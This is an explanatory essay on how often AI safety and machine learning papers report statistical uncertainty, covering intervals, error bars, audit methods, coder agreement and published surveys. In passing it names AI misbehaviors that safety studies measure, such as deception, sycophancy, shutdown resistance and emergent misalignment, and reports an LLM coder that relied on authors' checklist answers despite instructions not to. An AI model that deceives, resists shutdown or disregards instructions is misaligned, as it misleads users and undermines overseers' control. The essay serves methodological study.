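# How often AI safety papers report uncertainty, and what checklists require

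## What counts as reporting uncertainty

A paper reports uncertainty when it states how much a result could vary if someone ran the study again. It may do this with an interval around a number, an error bar on a chart, the spread of results over several runs, or a statistical test. This is important in machine learning because many papers rely on the share of test items on which a model behaved a certain way. Miller (2024) points out in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that such evaluations are experiments, but that the people who publish them usually print the best score in bold and don't necessarily test whether its lead could be due to chance.

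AI safety research studies how AI systems might cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Its papers often report how frequently a model behaves badly, and developers and regulators may rely on this rate when deciding whether the model is fit to release.

### AI safety papers and behavioral safety studies

There is no single authoritative definition of an AI safety paper, according to *Still a drop in the bucket*, from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a Georgetown University project that tracks research. ETO chose a very broad definition, trained a classifier on it, and counted about 45,000 articles from 2018 to 2023. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* used a language model to read the title and abstract of every paper accepted at three large machine learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) from 2019 through 2026, and counted 2,328 safety papers, or 4.2% of the total.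 *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) started with hand-written lists of 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then filtered the results with a language model, and ended with 2,874 papers that matched only safety keywords.

These totals cover different venues and years, so they don't contradict each other, but much of the difference clearly comes from how "AI safety paper" is defined. A workable middle definition is a paper whose central question is how AI systems could cause harm, or how to measure, prevent or contain that harm. Anyone auditing a set of papers still has to write down a precise rule for which ones count.

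A behavioral safety study has a narrower aim, which is to measure how often a model shows a safety-relevant behavior, such as deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) or resistance to shutdown. Researchers write test questions, collect the model's responses, and have people or an LLM judge (a language model that scores another model's outputs) label each one. *Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026), a critique of research on humanlike misbehavior in language models, reduces the resulting claim to a template: under setting S and evaluator E, behavior B occurs at rate p. Most problems with uncertainty come from quoting p without specifying S and E.

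### Twelve responses out of a hundred

Suppose researchers ask a model 100 different questions and collect one response to each. An LLM judge flags 12 of the responses as deceptive, and the researchers report a deception rate of 12% in the abstract.

With another 100 questions of the same kind, the judge might have flagged 9 responses, or 16. This noise can be large compared with the differences that papers report. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing evaluation results, reports that two evaluations of the same model can differ by more than the published gap between two models. A reader cannot judge the noise from 12% alone, because that figure could come from 3 responses out of 25 or from 300 out of 2,500, and the smaller sample is much noisier.

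The standard deviation is the spread of individual results around their mean. If each flagged response scores 1 and every other response scores 0, the mean is 0.12 and the standard deviation is √(0.12 × 0.88), about 0.32. For yes/no data, readers can calculate the standard deviation from the rate alone, so reporting it adds no information, and collecting more responses doesn't shrink it.

The standard error estimates how much a mean or rate would vary if the whole study were repeated many times. It equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the sample size, which for a rate p over n responses gives √(p(1 − p)/n). Here it is about 3.2 percentage points. Halving it takes four times as many responses.

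A confidence interval is a range built by a procedure that covers the true value in a stated share of repetitions, usually 95%. The textbook formula, the rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, gives 5.6% to 18.4%, but it misses the 95% target in samples of this size. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, a paper on evaluations with few data points, simulated thousands of test results from known true rates and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. With 100 questions, the textbook 95% interval did so only 92.5% of the time. Its coverage also changes erratically with the true rate. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated that with 100 observations the coverage is 95.2% if the true rate is 10.6%, and 91.1% if it is 10.7%.

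Both groups recommend the Wilson interval for small samples. It includes every true rate that could plausibly have produced the observed 12%, with the standard error calculated from that rate. If the true rate were 7%, the standard error would be about 2.6 points, and 12% would be 1.96 standard errors above the true rate, just inside the limit. The 95% Wilson interval runs from about 7% to just under 20%, extending further above the estimate than below it. The same 12% from 25 responses would give an interval of about 4% to 30%, and from 2,500 responses about 11% to 13%.

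The choice of formula matters most when a behavior is rare, as it often is in safety work. If the judge flags none of the 100 responses as deceptive, the textbook standard error is zero and the interval contains only 0%, as if it were certain that the model never deceives. The Wilson interval for the same result runs from 0% to about 3.7%.

A significance test assumes a hypothesis, usually that there is no difference, and calculates how often chance alone would produce data at least as far from it as the observed data. This frequency is the P value, and researchers conventionally call a result significant when its P value is below 0.05. Say a second model deceives in 20 of 100 separate test questions. The gap is 8 points, with a standard error of about 5.2 points and a 95% interval from roughly −2 to 18. The interval includes zero, so the gap isn't significant (P is about 0.12). That isn't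 evidence that the models are equally honest, since a gap of 15 points would also fit the data.

### What the interval covers

An interval of 7% to 20% around the 12% reflects only some of the reasons the result could have been different.

| Source of variation | What could have been different | Does the 7–20% interval cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled output | The model's random choice of words in answer to the same question | Yes |
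| Test question | Which 100 questions the researchers used | Yes, if the questions are independent draws from a wider pool |
| Prompt wording | Instructions or a template common to all the questions | No |
| LLM judge | The scoring model, its instructions, the cutoff for a flag | No, except for random slips on single responses |
| Human annotator | Who labels the responses or checks the judge | No, except for random slips on single responses |
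| Training seed | The number that fixes the random choices in training | No |

The two plain yes answers depend on the design. Miller splits the variance of a score into two parts, one from the choice of questions and one from the randomness of answers to a given question. One response to each of 100 questions captures both. If the researchers had collected 100 responses to a single question, the arithmetic would give the same 7% to 20%, but the interval would cover only the randomness of answers to that question. With ten responses to each of ten questions, the simple formula is wrong because answers to the same question tend to resemble each other. On one reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that accounting for similar grouping by passage tripled the standard error.

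The wider pool of questions is also partly fictional, because researchers write their test questions or have a model write them, and rarely draw them from an existing set. Miller calls the pool hypothetical and unseen. Someone who cares only about these 100 questions can leave the uncertainty from question choice out of the interval, which makes it narrower. According to *Silent Commitment Failure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (2026), the US standards agency NIST distinguished accuracy on the given questions from accuracy on the wider pool in February 2026, calling them benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. Either is legitimate, as long as researchers tell readers which one they mean.

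The judge deserves more scrutiny than it usually gets. Gupta and colleagues rescored the same model outputs from studies of emergent misalignment (training a model further on narrow data, after which it misbehaves broadly) using different judges and cutoff rules. The misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. A change that large would move the example's 12% well below the bottom of its interval. Gathering more responses doesn't fix this, because a lenient judge would score those leniently too.

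Human labels can also contain systematic error, even when agreement with them is high. DeceptionBench, a test set for deception, reported 97.1% agreement with human annotators. An audit by Gupta and colleagues found that 18% of its scenario prompts lacked the facts needed to determine the honest answer. Reporting an interval of any kind would not have revealed this systematic error.

Whether the training seed matters depends on the claim. If the claim is about how one released model behaves, no other training runs are needed. If the claim is that a training method produces deception, one trained model is a sample of one, however many responses it gives. Biologists call the mistake of treating such responses as independent samples pseudoreplication. *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* advises counting only independent samples in the sample size, which may be far fewer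 than the observations, and the same advice applies here.

The choice of data can matter more than the random seed. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) varied sources of randomness, including the model's starting values and the order of the training data, one at a time, 200 times each. The choice of data produced the most variation, and the limited size of the test set explained that variation well. These were ordinary benchmarks, so the ranking may not hold for safety studies, but it is a reason to worry about small test sets. Gupta and colleagues describe test sets in emergent misalignment research that often have around 50 questions and sometimes fewer than 10.

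### Why an unlabeled error bar is unreadable

An error bar is a mark around a value in a plot or table. Cumming, Fidler and Vaux (2007) warn in *Error bars in experimental biology* that it may show a standard deviation, a standard error, a confidence interval or something else, and that these give quite different information.

Three training runs with different seeds might give deception rates of 9%, 12% and 15%, with a mean of 12%. The standard deviation is 3 points, the standard error is 1.7 points, and the 95% confidence interval extends about 7.5 points either side of the mean (with only three values, the standard error is multiplied by 4.3 instead of 1.96). An author could honestly use any of these three measures for the error bars, and the longest bars would be more than four times the length of the shortest.

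Readers need to know what error bars represent before using them to compare two results. *Error bars* (Krzywinski and Altman, 2013) shows pairs of means, each based on ten observations, with error bars that just touch. The plots look identical, but the P value for the difference is 0.0003 if the bars show standard deviations and 0.005 if they show 95% confidence intervals. If they show standard errors, it is 0.17, which is little evidence of a difference.

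Researchers also follow no single convention for what error bars show. Krzywinski and Altman looked at the figure panels with error bars in the 2012 volume of *Nature Methods* and found that 45% showed standard deviations, 49% showed standard errors, and 5% didn't state the type. Only one figure used 95% confidence intervals.

When AI developers plot error bars, they mostly plot one standard error to each side, according to *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* (Arawjo, 2026). Such a bar covers the true value about 68% of the time in large samples. With three observations, the figure drops to 58%, according to *Common misconceptions about data analysis and statistics*. Arawjo also found unclear labels. The company Scale AI prints a plus-or-minus figure that its leaderboard describes only as a range. Anthropic's label on some recent results mentions bootstrap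 sampling within problems (repeatedly re-drawing from the data to see how much the result varies) but doesn't state whether the bar is a standard error or an interval. Taken literally, this method would leave out variation from the choice of problems, so the reader has to guess which sources of variation the bar includes as well as which type of bar it is. The one exception Arawjo came across was METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which clearly labeled its 95% intervals.

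### Four claims that are easy to confuse

"This paper reports uncertainty" can mean any of the following:

1. The paper reports some uncertainty, somewhere.
2. The paper reports uncertainty for its main claim.
3. The authors state what the uncertainty covers: the type of bar or interval, and the sources of variation behind it.
4. The authors computed it correctly for the design they used.

A paper might give a 12% deception rate in its abstract and, in an appendix, a chart of math scores with unlabeled error bars. Someone who searches the text for error bars would count this paper as reporting uncertainty, even though it reports none for the deception rate, its main result.

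Suppose the authors revise the abstract to "12% ± 3.2". The main claim now has an uncertainty, but readers can't tell what 3.2 is. Suppose the authors then explain that it is a standard error that reflects both the sampling of outputs and the choice of questions. The paper now properly states what the error covers, but the number may still be wrong. If the 100 responses came from ten questions with ten responses each, the authors applied a formula for independent responses to data that aren't independent.

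A paper can report confidence intervals and still calculate them incorrectly. Miller praises the technical report on Meta's Llama 3 models as a notable exception for giving confidence intervals on many evaluations, but argues that a number of them are wrong. The reading-comprehension intervals are probably too narrow, because several questions share each passage. Others are probably too wide, because the Llama team used a formula meant for yes/no scores on tests that award partial credit.

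A keyword search is often enough to find some reported uncertainty in a paper. Checking whether that uncertainty applies to the main claim is harder, because someone has to work out what the main claim is. The guidance for the NeurIPS conference's checklist, which *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) reprints, ties a "yes" to the experiments behind the main claims. Correctness is the hardest to check from outside, because it depends on how many questions, responses and training runs are behind each number and how the authors combined them. If a paper omits those counts, a reader can't confirm the interval without the raw data.

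## Counting the papers that report uncertainty

An audit estimates a reporting rate, which is the share of eligible papers that report uncertainty by a stated criterion. The auditor chooses a list of papers, draws a random sample from it, and decides which of the sampled papers are eligible, meaning that they contain experiments to which the criterion applies. The auditor then writes the criteria and codes the papers, reading each one and recording, by fixed rules, whether it meets each criterion. A second person independently codes some of the same papers so that the auditor can report how well the two agree. Finally, the auditor reports an uncertainty interval for the reporting rate, because the rate is estimated from a sample.

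### A list to sample from

The list of 2,328 safety papers from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS mentioned earlier is convenient because its makers published every decision along with the language model's reasoning. The model sorted 55,794 accepted papers into four classes and assigned each safety paper to one of 17 subfields. For 2026, the list covers only ICLR and ICML.

The list leaves out preprints, workshop papers and posts by AI laboratories, where much safety work appears, so a rate based on it describes only main-conference papers. A model given only the abstract can also misclassify a paper. Auditors can discard a wrongly included paper on reading it, but they never see the ones that were wrongly excluded. The list's makers call the border between safety and neighboring classes, such as truthfulness and fairness, inherently fuzzy. Checking a small extra sample from those classes would give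 a rough estimate of how many safety papers the list misses.

The papers are spread unevenly across topics. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, accounts for 657 of the 2,328 papers, and scheming and deception for only 34. A simple random sample of 150 would contain about 42 papers on interpretability and two on scheming and deception. Someone auditing behavioral safety studies would do better to code all 34, plus the 55 papers on evaluations of dangerous capabilities. The papers are also spread unevenly across years, with 999 from 2026, so anyone looking for a trend should sample a fixed number from each year.

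### Eligibility and criteria

A mathematical proof doesn't need error bars, so most audits exclude purely theoretical papers. In *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) used a language model to label 56,800 papers from five AI conferences and kept the 52,328 (92%) it classified as empirical. Excluding theoretical papers therefore makes little difference at a typical machine learning conference, but it could matter more for a list with many policy or theory papers.

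Some criteria apply to only a fraction of the empirical papers. In *Assessing Reproducibility in Evolutionary Computation*, Da Ros, Začiragić and colleagues (2026) coded 168 conference papers on algorithms that search for solutions by imitating natural selection. They found statistical tests in 82 papers (48.81%) and a correction for running multiple tests in 23 (13.69%). Among the papers that ran a test, the share with a correction is 28%. It would be higher still among papers that ran several tests, which are the only ones that need the correction.

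The criteria should give a separate column to each of the four claims distinguished earlier, from reporting some uncertainty to calculating it correctly. The NeurIPS checklist item merges several of them. As printed in the alignment paper *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026), the question asks whether error bars are "suitably and correctly defined", while the guidance allows a "yes" if error bars, intervals or tests accompany the experiments behind the main claims. If the count used this item as a single criterion, one coder could reasonably answer "yes" for a main result with unlabeled error bars, and another could answer "no".

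An invented audit shows how much these choices matter. Suppose coders read 150 sampled papers and find an error bar, interval or test somewhere in 48 of them. The rate is 32%, with a 95% Wilson interval of about 25% to 40%. Suppose also that 30 of the 150 papers contain no experiments, and that only 36 of the 48 report uncertainty for their main claim. The same coding sheet then gives four different rates:

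| Criterion | All 150 papers | The 120 papers with experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Any error bar, interval or test | 32% (25–40%) | 40% (32–49%) |
| One for the main claim | 24% (18–31%) | 30% (23–39%) |

A writer could quote 24% to alarm readers or 40% to reassure them. Both figures are correct, but neither means much unless the writer also states the criterion and the denominator.

The intervals in the table cover only sampling error. An auditor who codes every paper on a list, such as all 34 on deception, has no sampling error for that list, though coding errors remain. Very small samples leave the rate very uncertain. If 5 out of 10 papers met a criterion, the interval would run from 24% to 76%, and a pilot on alignment papers discussed later has a sample of that size.

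A paper may also contain several experiments and report uncertainty for only some of them. *Who Annotates in NLP?*, an audit of how language-processing papers describe their human annotators, dealt with a similar problem by coding each annotation task separately, which gave 72 tasks in 41 papers. An uncertainty audit could code each headline number separately too. The interval around its estimate would then have to account for numbers from the same paper tending to be similar.

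A "no" in the coding sheet doesn't mean the science is poor. Hullman (2026) argues in *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review* that machine-detectable signals, including statistical significance, haven't been established as general measures of quality, and that authors shift effort toward whatever signal reviewers reward. If a conference ranked papers by whether they had error bars, more papers would probably include them, but the error bars wouldn't necessarily cover the right sources of variation.

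### Agreement between human coders

Human coding is the usual standard for judging other methods, so auditors need to know how consistent it is. Raw agreement can look better than it is. If each of two coders answered "no" for 90% of papers at random, they would still agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

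Suppose two coders read the same 50 papers, agree on 44 (88%), and each answer "yes" for 17. Chance alone would produce 55% agreement, so kappa is (0.88 − 0.55) / (1 − 0.55), or about 0.73. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Kappa becomes erratic when nearly every answer is the same. If one coder answers "yes" for all 20 papers and the other for 19 of them, they agree on 95% of the papers, but kappa is zero. Reporting the counts of agreements and disagreements alongside kappa is safer.

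The bachelor's thesis *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Classify Scientific Papers* (Wielinga, 2026, Delft University of Technology) provides some direct evidence on how consistently people apply the uncertainty criterion. Five people applied the NeurIPS checklist to about 80 papers from the 2024 conference. On the item about error bars and statistical significance, three of the four pairs of coders agreed perfectly and the fourth had a kappa of 0.29, for an average of 0.82. Each person coded roughly 20 papers, so each pair could have shared only about five, and one or two disagreements could account for the low kappa. Trained readers can therefore disagree on this item, but the sample is too small to show how often they do.

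Careful human coding is also expensive. Coding the 41 papers in *Who Annotates in NLP?* cost about €6,300 in staff time, or roughly €150 per paper, including settling disagreements. An uncertainty audit has fewer questions per paper and should cost less, but the expense explains why auditors look for automatic methods.

### Keyword searches and language models

A keyword search looks for phrases such as "confidence interval" or "error bars". It takes very little effort, and an early count of ICLR 2017 papers, covered in the next section, used one. It misses papers that report a result as "71.2 ± 0.4" without naming the quantity, or that show uncertainty only as a shaded band in a chart. It also flags papers that only discuss intervals from other work.

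Checklists are a particularly bad source of false matches. The checklist in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* contains the phrases "error bars", "confidence intervals" and "statistical significance tests". That paper does report 95% intervals, but a search would also flag a paper whose authors had answered "no" to the same checklist question. If a conference began printing checklists in its papers, the keyword rate would jump that year even if nobody had changed how they report results. Deleting the checklist from each paper before searching would prevent these false matches.

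A language model can read the sentence around a phrase, so it should make fewer of these mistakes, though how many it makes depends heavily on the question. Coakley and colleagues refined their prompts on 400 papers that people had already coded, then checked the results by hand on another 160. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the share of the model's "yes" answers that are right with the share of qualifying papers it finds. The score exceeded 90% for six of nine items.

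Those items were mostly concrete, such as whether a paper links to its code, and none concerned uncertainty. The team had already dropped any item that scored below 75% during development, including the paper's goal and its contribution, which authors express in many different ways. The stricter uncertainty criterion may have the same problem, because a coder has to identify the main claim before checking whether it has an error bar.

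Da Ros and colleagues used a small, cheap model, GPT-5 nano, and got weaker results. Its answers matched the human answers 76.8% of the time on average, with a kappa of 0.67. Much of the disagreement was over whether an item was absent or didn't apply, and merging those two answers raised kappa to 0.75. This is a good reason to settle eligibility before coding anything else. The team also wrongly interprets a kappa of 0.67 as disagreement on about 33% of answers. Kappa isn't a percentage of agreement, and the 76.8% match rate implies disagreement on about 23%.

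Wielinga gave the Delft team's NeurIPS papers to another model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, which correctly classified all 20 as empirical, theoretical or a mixture. This classification would help decide which papers are eligible. But the 95% interval for its accuracy runs from 84% to 100%, and only two of the papers were purely theoretical, so the test gives little evidence of whether the model can identify the papers an auditor would exclude.

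The statistical-significance item was among those where the model did worse and the human coders disagreed more. Wielinga traced some of the model's errors to papers that put error bars or other details in a separately downloaded supplement. The model had only the main file, so it answered "no". These errors lower the measured reporting rate, whereas keyword searches that match words in the checklist raise it.

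Another thesis from the same project tested whether a model checks the paper or relies on its authors' checklist answers. Opritoiu (2026), in *Analysis of Results in the ML Research Field*, took ten papers whose checklists claimed a code link that didn't exist. In eight of them, the model drew its evidence from the checklist and ignored the main text. It still did this when told in capital letters not to use the authors' answer, and stopped only when the checklist was removed.

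Opritoiu's model was right about access to code and data in 79% of 76 papers, about computing resources in 80% and about experimental settings in 96%. A single prompt asked about all three. Opritoiu suspects that combining the questions made the model miss details it had found when asked about them separately, but didn't isolate that effect. Opritoiu also found that converting papers to plain text removed the charts and made the answers worse. This would be a serious problem for an uncertainty audit, since many papers show error bars only in charts. Coakley et al. and Da Ros et al. both gave their models plain text.

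Accuracy has to be measured separately from user satisfaction. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant* (2024) describes a trial at NeurIPS 2024 in which most authors found a model's comments on their checklist answers helpful, but a notable share also encountered inaccuracies.

None of these tests used a set of safety papers, and the one that covered error bars was small. An auditor who uses a language model should therefore measure its accuracy on a hand-coded part of the sample. The evidence also favors giving the model the complete PDF and any supplement, without the checklist, and asking it to support each "yes" with a quotation.

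### Correcting the rate for coding errors

An auditor can use simple arithmetic to correct the rate for the method's mistakes, given its sensitivity and specificity on the hand-coded papers. Sensitivity is the share of papers the method flags among those that report uncertainty. Specificity is the share it leaves unflagged among those that don't.

Return to the invented audit, but suppose that a keyword search flagged the 48 papers, with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.80. If the true reporting rate is p, the search flags 95% of the papers that report uncertainty and 20% of those that don't:

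flagged share = 0.95p + 0.20(1 − p)

The flagged share is 0.32. Solving for p gives the general formula:

p = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

p = (0.32 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.12 / 0.75 = 16%

The numerator subtracts the 20% of papers that the search would flag even if none reported uncertainty. If all of them reported it, the search would flag 95%. The denominator is the difference between these two rates, and dividing by it puts the result back on a scale from 0% to 100%. Epidemiologists use the same correction, called the Rogan–Gladen estimator, for imperfect medical tests.

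The correction is so large because the search wrongly flags many papers. If 16% of the 150 papers report uncertainty, the search finds about 23 of those 24. Even with a specificity of 0.80, it also wrongly flags about 25 of the other 126, so more than half of its 48 matches are false.

The interval needs the same correction. Applying the formula to both ends of the original 25% to 40% gives about 7% to 26%. This range is still too narrow because it leaves out the uncertainty in sensitivity and specificity. Suppose the auditor estimated specificity from 50 hand-coded papers that report no uncertainty, and the search left 40 of them unflagged. The 95% interval for specificity runs from 67% to 89%. At 89%, the corrected reporting rate would be 25%, and at 67%, slightly below zero, which is impossible. From the search alone, the auditor can't rule out that almost none of the papers report uncertainty.

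Sensitivity matters much less here, because most of the papers don't report uncertainty. Lowering it from 0.95 to 0.85 would raise the corrected rate only from 16% to 18%. An auditor with a limited budget for hand-coding should include plenty of papers without error bars in the hand-coded sample.

The correction also assumes that the method makes mistakes at the same rate in the full sample as in the hand-coded papers. For example, a specificity measured on papers without a printed checklist would be far too high for papers that have one. It's often simpler to use the search as a first pass and have people read everything it flags. Here they would read 48 papers instead of 150, remove about 25 false matches, and miss about one paper that reports uncertainty.

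## What surveys of machine learning papers found

Each survey of uncertainty reporting in machine learning covers one conference, one field or one type of paper, and the reporting rates range from 3% to 65%. The rates vary partly because some fields report uncertainty more often than others, and partly because the survey teams counted different things.

### Two counts from 2017

Bajgar, Kadlec and Kleindienst (2018), in *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance*, ran a keyword search on all 194 papers accepted at ICLR 2017. Eleven contained the phrase "confidence interval", and another 11 contained at least one of nine terms for hypothesis testing, such as "p-value", "t-test" or "ANOVA". No paper was in both groups, so 22 papers (11%) had a match. The share is 12% if only the roughly 180 papers that appeared to have an experiments or evaluation section are counted.

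The count has the weaknesses of keyword searches described earlier. Bajgar and colleagues note that their figure for testing terms may be an upper bound, but they didn't search for standard deviations, standard errors or error bars. Their count is good evidence that few authors named an interval or a test, but it is weak evidence of how often authors reported uncertainty in general.

Their main concern was that researchers often train a network several times, pick the run that does best on a validation set (data held back for choosing between runs), and publish only that run's test score. Four papers at ICLR 2017 reported results on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, and none gave a confidence interval, a significance test or an average over several runs.

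Bajgar and colleagues trained the same image classifier many times, changing only its random starting values and the order of the training data. Its accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.67 percentage points, so the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 0.95 points (0.67 × √2). When they ranked the published results on the same dataset, the median gap between one result and the next was 0.86 points. Chance therefore often produces a difference between two runs of the same network that is at least as large as a typical published improvement.

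For *NIPS - Not Even Wrong?* (2018), Király, Mateen and Sonabend read papers instead of searching them. From all 679 papers at NIPS 2017, the conference now called NeurIPS, they selected those that used tabular data and proposed a new method for supervised learning (learning to predict labels from labeled examples). Two people coded each paper, and a third stepped in when they disagreed. They excluded two papers on which the three couldn't agree, leaving 121.

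Of the 121 papers, 39 (32%) gave confidence intervals for the method's performance. Four of 120 (3%) made a formal statistical comparison with another method, such as a significance test. According to the paper-by-paper results, three of those four also gave intervals, so 40 of the 121 (33%) did at least one of the two.

None of the 39 papers with intervals explained how the authors had derived them. This strict criterion required a formula or a reference, so a caption that read "95% confidence intervals over 10 runs" would apparently have failed. Some of the 39 papers may therefore have labeled their error bars, but readers still had to guess the formula.

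Király and colleagues also checked whether authors separated claims about one trained model from claims about the training method. Only 9 of the 121 papers (7%) did. This distinction determines whether an interval has to include variation between training seeds.

The coders agreed fairly well on whether a paper gave intervals, with a kappa between 0.61 and 0.72 for the three pairs. For formal comparisons, kappa was 0.67 and 0.79 for two pairs but only 0.19 for the third. Kappa is erratic when almost every answer is "no", as it was here, so the low value isn't strong evidence of careless coding. The share of papers with formal comparisons was clearly small, but a few different coding decisions could have doubled it.

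### Machine translation papers from 2010 to 2020

Each of those surveys covers a single year, but Marie, Fujita and Rubino (2021) covered eleven years in *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research*. They searched the main conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics for papers with "MT" or "translation" in the title, and kept the 769 that compared at least two translation systems. They then recorded whether the authors had tested the statistical significance of any difference in automatic scores. A paper counted as a "yes" if at least one comparison was tested, even if it contained many others.

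The share of papers that ran a test was highest in 2011, at 65.0% (26 of 40 papers), and fell sharply from 2016. With so few papers in 2011, each one moved the rate by 2.5 points. Small samples are less likely to explain the later decline, because the survey includes 94 to 115 papers a year from 2018 on.

One likely cause is that authors increasingly copied competitors' scores from earlier papers. The paired bootstrap, a common test in this field, repeatedly redraws sentences from the test set and checks how often one system still beats the other. It needs both systems' translations, but someone who copies a score usually has only the score. Copying was rare before 2015, but nearly 40% of papers did it in 2019 and 2020. Copying probably explains only part of the decline, since most papers in those years didn't do it.

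Many authors judged a difference by its size instead of testing whether it was statistically significant. Marie and colleagues show why this is unreliable. They took the output of a Japanese-to-English system that scored 25.5 on BLEU, the standard measure of overlap with a human translation, and replaced one sentence with the same token repeated 10,000 times. The score fell to 18.7. Most researchers would consider a 6.8-point gap enormous, but the significance test found no significant difference. The test compares the two outputs on bootstrap samples of their sentences, and about 37% of these samples leave out the altered sentence, so the outputs score the same on them.

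A significance test can also leave out an important source of variation. In another comparison, one system beat a second by a significant 1.1 BLEU points. On chrF, a measure that agrees better with human judgments, the second system was very slightly ahead, and the difference wasn't significant. The bootstrap accounts for the choice of test sentences but not the choice of measure. A paper that tested only the BLEU scores would have counted as a "yes" in the survey, even though its conclusion depended on the measure used.

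The pattern may extend beyond translation. Marie and colleagues cite a 2018 paper by Dror and colleagues, which found that researchers in natural language processing value experimental results highly but rarely test them for statistical significance.

### The 445 benchmark papers

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) is the most relevant survey for AI safety. It reviews papers that introduce language model benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Many behavioral safety studies have the same basic design.

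They began with 46,114 papers from six conferences: ICML, ICLR and NeurIPS from 2018 to 2024, and ACL, NAACL and EMNLP from 2020 to 2024. They then narrowed these down in three steps:

1. A keyword search kept 2,189 papers with "benchmark" and either "LLM" or "language model" in the title or abstract.
2. A language model, GPT-4o mini, read the titles and abstracts and kept 522 that appeared to introduce a suitable benchmark.
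3. A team of 29 expert reviewers checked those 522 papers and kept 445.

The second step could have removed papers that belonged in the review. Bean and colleagues checked it on 50 papers, nine of which belonged. The model kept eight of the nine, or 89%, but with so few papers the 95% interval runs from 57% to 98%. Any papers removed by mistake would bias the 16% figure only if they reported uncertainty more or less often than the papers that were kept.

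One expert coded each paper. For the statistics item, the expert described in free text how the authors aggregated and compared their results. A second person translated each description into a short list of standard codes, and the expert checked the translation. Two experts independently coded 46 of the papers. Their agreement averaged 68% across 30 questions and ranged from 32% to 95% on individual questions. The published agreement scores don't include the statistics question, so they don't show how reliable the 16% figure is.

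Bean and colleagues describe the 16% figure in two ways, so what it counts is also unclear. In their results section, they report that 16.0% of the papers "used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare the results". In their recommendations, they write that only 16.0% "conducted any statistical testing". The figure corresponds to 71 papers either way, but a paper that gives standard deviations without running a test meets only the first description.

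The team published its coding on Hugging Face. The standard codes for statistics include "Mean", "Std" (for a standard deviation or variance), "Tests" and "Other". In the first 19 rows, five papers are coded "Std" and one is coded "Tests", so six (32%) would meet the broad description and one (5%) would meet the narrow one. These rows are too few to show which description fits the 16%, and they aren't a random sample. Counting the codes across all 445 papers should settle it.

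The coding in the same rows could be generous. WebShop, a benchmark in which models shop online, is coded "Std" because some of its charts have error bars or standard deviations. That supports the weakest of the four claims distinguished earlier, that a paper reports some uncertainty somewhere. In another paper, on transferring skills between dialogue tasks, the expert couldn't tell whether a figure was a range or a standard deviation. That paper is coded only "Mean", so it may have missed a "yes" because of an unclear label.

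In a survey of 445 papers that introduced language model benchmarks, 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. That wording follows the broad description of the result and is the safest to cite until someone checks the full dataset. The result doesn't show that 84% of AI papers lack error bars, because the survey covers only one type of paper and might not have counted papers with error bars that weren't used to compare models.

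The paper's recommendation is stricter than either description. It calls for uncertainty estimates on all of a benchmark's primary scores. When confidence intervals would take too much computation, it suggests discussing their omission as a limitation. If the 16% includes papers with uncertainty on only some of their scores, fewer than 16% meet this recommendation.

### The safety benchmarks in the codebook

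Bean and colleagues classify 8.1% of the benchmarks (about 36) as measuring alignment, which broadly means whether a model behaves as people intend. They don't give a separate rate of uncertainty reporting for this group.

Only one of the first 19 rows of the codebook covers an alignment benchmark. The benchmark has models negotiate with each other and checks, among other things, whether their offers match their private notes. If a model offers less than it wrote that it would accept, that inconsistency is relevant to safety. The benchmark has the codes "Mean" and "Std", so it would meet the broad description. The expert who coded it complained that it mixed alignment with agency, negotiation skill and the ability to model other minds.

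One paper can't provide a rate for safety benchmarks. An auditor could calculate a rate by filtering the full codebook for alignment, but it would rest on only about 36 papers. If six of them reported uncertainty, the rate would be 17%, with a 95% interval of 8% to 32% for similar papers in general. The auditor would also need to reread the papers to decide which are behavioral safety studies, because some alignment benchmarks may measure little more than whether a model follows formatting instructions. The review also leaves out safety studies that don't introduce a new benchmark.

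### Papers that test for significance and get it wrong

These surveys all counted whether authors reported something, without checking the calculations. *The Prevalence of Errors in Machine Learning Experiments* (Shepperd, Guo and colleagues, 2019) looked for errors that a reader can detect without the original data. It covered 49 papers on software defect prediction, which uses machine learning to find the parts of a program most likely to contain bugs.

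Thirteen of the 49 papers (27%) used significance tests. Twelve of them ran more than one test and therefore needed a stricter threshold. The median number of tests in these papers was 100. With that many tests and no real differences, about five p-values would fall below the usual threshold of 0.05 by chance. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which would lower it to 0.0005. Six papers made no correction. A seventh corrected some of its tests but left 84 uncorrected.

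Counting only significance tests gives these papers a reporting rate of 27%. Removing the seven papers with this error leaves six, or 12% of the total. The share with correct analyses could be even lower, because Shepperd and colleagues checked for only one kind of statistical mistake.

The other errors were in the results. A model that predicts defects either flags a part of the program or leaves it unflagged, and each decision can be right or wrong. The four resulting counts determine most of the usual performance scores. Shepperd and colleagues worked backwards from the published scores to the counts and checked whether they were consistent. Some scores were outside their possible range, for example, and others implied a different share of defective parts from the one reported.

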